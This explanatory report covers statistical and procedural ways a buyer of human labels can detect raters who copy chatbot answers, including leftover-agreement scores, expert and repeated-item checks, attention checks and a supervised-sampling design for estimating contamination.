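The fifth step removes agreement that raters can reach without paying attention to the item. If only 5% of comments are toxic, two raters who always click "not toxic" agree every time. Their answers match just as often when compared across different comments, so they score zero.

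The table shows 100 comparisons in which the buyer's chatbot preferred answer A. Each copier asked the same chatbot separately and got A in 90 of them, because the chatbot's answers vary at random between runs.

| Pair of raters | Both chose A | Only the first chose A | Only the second chose A | Both chose B | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
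| Two honest raters | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Two copiers | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| An honest rater and a copier | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 66% | 66% | 0 |

The honest raters both chose B on 15 items, compared with the 9 expected by chance. They had noticed something about those items that the chatbot's label didn't reflect. The copiers agreed more often, but no more than a buyer who knows the chatbot's label would expect by chance.

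Sorting by the chatbot's label is essential. If the chatbot preferred B on another 100 items, with the same pattern reversed, then without sorting the copiers would score 32 points and the honest raters 20.

### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues treat the items as independent draws from one source and the raters as interchangeable. They also assume that a careful rater's answer is related to a chatbot's answer only through the true answer. They measure the agreement left over after accounting for the chatbot's label z as

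I(X₁; X₂ | Z) = Σ_z P(z) Σ |P(x₁, x₂ | z) − P(x₁ | z) P(x₂ | z)|,

where x₁ and x₂ are two raters' labels and the inner sum covers every possible pair of them.

The strongest guarantee covers every way of cheating. It requires the buyer's chatbot labels to remove nearly all the agreement between copiers and nearly all the relation between their labels and the truth. This condition usually failed in the researchers' tests, even when the buyer and the copiers used the same model.

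A weaker guarantee requires only that two honest raters have more leftover agreement than either two copiers or one copier and one honest rater. It covers raters who judge some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest, but not raters who form an opinion on every item and then blend it with the chatbot's, for example by answering "yes" if either opinion is "yes".

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on two datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts. The weaker condition held in almost every test where the buyer and the copiers used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where leftover agreement was 0.256 between copies of the model and 0.225 between people. This exception matters to buyers of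 preference labels because copiers could outscore honest raters if they were numerous enough to be paired mostly with each other.

### How well it finds copiers

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% almost always gave the most common label. The table gives the average AUC for separating the simulated cheats from the original raters in the preference data. The "error model" is an older method that estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rates together.

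| Model the copiers used | Simple agreement | Error model | Agreement beyond the chatbot's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method helped most with GPT-4, the strongest of the models. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, the new method's AUC was 0.77 or less, while the older methods scored 0.45 or less, which is worse than guessing. With the weaker models, the error model did better. All five models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

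An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing individual raters. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters catches only about 43% of cheats. True performance may be somewhat better, because some of the original raters could have been cheating too.

The buyer doesn't need a chatbot label for every item. Chatbot labels for half the items were enough to beat the version without them in all but one of the tested combinations, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough. Zhang and colleagues tried a rougher version for written work, using reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 converted each review into 19 judgments on points such as novelty and clarity, and a program removed whatever the review shared with an AI review before comparing it with other people's reviews. This worked better than comparing the reviews directly, but Zhang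 and colleagues describe it as a preliminary step.

### Where the score fails

The buyer may condition on the wrong model. Suppose two raters copy a chatbot that she didn't use, and it gives them identical answers. Of the 100 items her chatbot labeled A, theirs labels 70 A and 30 B. The copiers agree on every item, compared with the 58% expected by chance, so they score 42 points while the honest raters score only 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each rater's lowest result. This worked best overall when the copiers used two models and the buyer had labels from both. A copier could still score well by using a model the buyer didn't include.

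Random changes don't help a copier, whose expected score stays at zero. A rater who mixes copying with honest work is harder to catch. In the example, someone who copies half the time scores about 6 points when paired with honest raters, while a fully honest rater scores 12. With 180 comparisons, roughly the average in the preference data, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Many part-time copiers would therefore look like honest raters who had unusual opinions or difficult items.

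The score also can't separate honest raters from copiers on questions where people's own answers match the chatbot's. If honest raters choose A on 98% of the items where the chatbot does, and their few exceptions are unrelated to one another, they score zero. Copying does little damage to such labels, but a buyer who dismissed everyone with a low score would dismiss honest people. If the AI is much more accurate than the raters, the leftover agreement may consist of shared human mistakes, and those mistakes would raise the score.

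### Repeated items and expert checks

A buyer can also check raters one at a time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that a rater judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If an expert labels some of the same comparisons, the two agree with probability

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c is high when the rater and the expert both have clear preferences and usually favour the same answer. On a pair that people split 60% to 40%, with an expert drawn from the same population, c is only 0.04. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who never reads anything agrees 50% of the time.

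The buyer can instead show a rater some comparisons twice. The two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. This check needs no expert and works even when people disagree with one another, because it compares each rater only with himself.

The next table applies both formulas to a buyer who accepts a 5% risk of each error and wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time.

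| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that people split 60/40 | 52% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
| Expert, on pairs that people split 95/5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeated items, with δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

Real datasets contain both close and clear comparisons. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert test needed between 100 and 500 labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

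Repeating an item catches raters who guess but not those who copy from a chatbot, because the chatbot will usually give the same answer both times. Reversing the order of the two responses the second time might expose some copiers, since the open models that Awuni and colleagues tested often changed their choice when the order changed. But better models may be less affected by order, and order can influence honest raters too.

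### Paying for careful work

Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay when it can see quality only through such checks. The company offers a contract, and the rater decides how much effort to put into being careful. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could observe quality directly.

One contract pays a bonus to raters who pass a set number of checks, and another pays in proportion to the share passed. With n checks, the company's shortfall from the benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. When n is large, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half under the bonus. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These results assume that raters dislike uncertain pay.

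Copying from a chatbot undermines both contracts. A rater who uses one consistent chatbot can pass nearly all the repeated items with little effort, so the company would be paying him for the behaviour it wants to prevent. It could instead pay for agreement beyond what copying the chatbot's label would produce, but then raters would gain by finding a model the company hadn't checked.

### Known answers and attention checks

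Buyers often mix in questions whose answers they already know. These still catch people who click at random, but a chatbot will usually answer them correctly, and most preference comparisons have no correct answer. A more useful version would use comparisons on which supervised people reliably choose one answer and popular chatbots choose the other. A rater who chose the chatbots' answer on eight out of ten of these would be worth investigating. The buyer would have to replace the questions as models changed.

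Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", have a similar weakness. Researchers designed them to catch inattentive people, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, but language models can easily follow written instructions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave an AI agent 20 kinds of attention check 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials. He estimated that the agent cost about $0.05 per survey, compared with a typical payment of $1.50.

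Passing an attention check is now almost no evidence that a person answered. But Westwood generated most of the answers without having the agent fill in the web forms, so the 99.8% pass rate doesn't show how often it would get through a live survey unnoticed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent would also have to maintain an account over many surveys while the platform monitored its device and behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, and two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Their objection is still reasonable, because passing one survey doesn't show that an agent can maintain an account under that monitoring.

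The live test by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues supports a middle position. Only five of their 12 checks were useful. The others either missed nearly all the AI agents or failed more than 16% of the people who took the survey in person. One of the useful checks was a standard bot filter, and the rest examined typing, hid instructions that only a machine would read, or set tasks that AI does suspiciously well. Together, the five caught all six agents that outside experts had built without knowing the checks, but missed the one built with full knowledge of them. Buyers should therefore keep their checks secret and change them often.

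These checks are meant to detect agents, and the researchers warn that they may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers. People can also cheat without AI. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people abroad with poor English who wanted the money. Some Facebook users were buying and selling MTurk worker accounts.

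### Interviews and supervised sessions

An interviewer can ask a rater to explain a few of his recent choices. The answers are weak evidence, because an honest rater may have forgotten his reasons and one who copied from a chatbot may have read its reasons. A better test is to have him label new comparisons during the call and see whether his choices change. The threat of an interview may also deter cheating. The rater in the earlier example saved $5 per critique and risked a job worth $2,000. If he faces an interview after every 100 critiques, and it exposes half of the raters who always cheat, then cheating on all 100 saves him $500 but carries an expected loss of $1,000.

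Supervising people while they work gives the strongest evidence of human authorship. Westwood recommends that researchers who need high assurance consider face-to-face interviews or carefully vetted panels. Supervised labellers work in a room without phones, on computers that can't access chatbots, while somebody watches. If an ordinary label costs $1 and a supervised one costs $3, supervising 10,000 labels adds $20,000. Supervising a fifth of them adds $4,000, and the buyer can use that fifth to estimate contamination in the rest.

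### A design for 10,000 labels

The following design uses invented but plausible results:

1. The buyer recruits 200 raters who agree to work either at home or under supervision. She randomly assigns 40 to supervised sessions and 160 to work at home.
2. Each rater labels 50 comparisons, drawn at random from the same pool, with the two answers in random order. This gives 2,000 supervised labels and 8,000 open ones.
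3. She tells the home raters not to use AI and blocks copying on the page.
4. She has several popular chatbots label every comparison twice. The second run shows how often a copier's label would match hers.
5. She compares the three sets of labels on measures where people and chatbots differ.

| Measure | Supervised raters | Home raters | Chatbot | Estimated contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches the buyer's chatbot | 65% | 71% | 95% | 20% |
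| Rater prefers the longer answer | 52% | 56% | 70% | 22% |

The estimates come from rearranging the contamination formula. If h is the rate among supervised raters, o the rate among home raters and a the chatbot's rate, then

ε = (o − h) / (a − h).

For the first measure this is 6/30, or 20%. The standard error is approximately

√[(1 − ε)² Var(h) + Var(o)] / (a − h),

if the buyer knows the chatbot's rate precisely. Treating all 10,000 labels as independent gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 percentage points.

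That margin is too narrow because labels from the same rater resemble each other, and a rater who always copies contributes 50 copied labels. If honest raters' matching rates have a standard deviation of 7 points and one in five home raters copies every label, the margin grows to about 11 points. Contamination is then probably between 9% and 31%. Having 400 raters label 25 comparisons each would reduce the margin to about 9 points without requiring more labels.

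This design can reveal heavy contamination, but it can't confirm that contamination is as low as 1%, because the margin would again be about 11 points. It also doesn't identify the copiers. There is a similar distinction in research on careless survey answers. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* predicts that its statistical model will give solid estimates of the share of careless respondents but identify individual ones with only reasonable accuracy.

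The 20% is the share of fully copied labels that would explain the difference. It could mean that a fifth of the raters always copy, that everyone copies a fifth of the time, or that many people read a chatbot's opinion before making up their minds. Random clicking can hide some of the copying. If 20% of the home labels were copies and another 10% were coin flips, the matching rate would be 69.5% and the estimate would fall to 15%. Repeating some items would help the buyer notice the coin flips.

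The contamination estimate also depends on the chatbot's match rate. If the copiers used a model that matches hers only 85% of the time, the same 6-point difference would imply 30% contamination, so she should repeat the calculation with each chatbot's labels and report the range.

The central assumption is that, without AI, the home raters would have produced the same distribution of labels as the supervised ones. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but raters who depend on chatbots may drop out if assigned to a supervised session. Supervision may also make raters more careful or more tired. If home raters working without AI would have matched the chatbot 68% of the time instead of 65%, the true contamination would be 11%. The other assumptions are that nobody in the supervised room used AI and that supervised raters had not already absorbed a chatbot's preferences from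 their other work.
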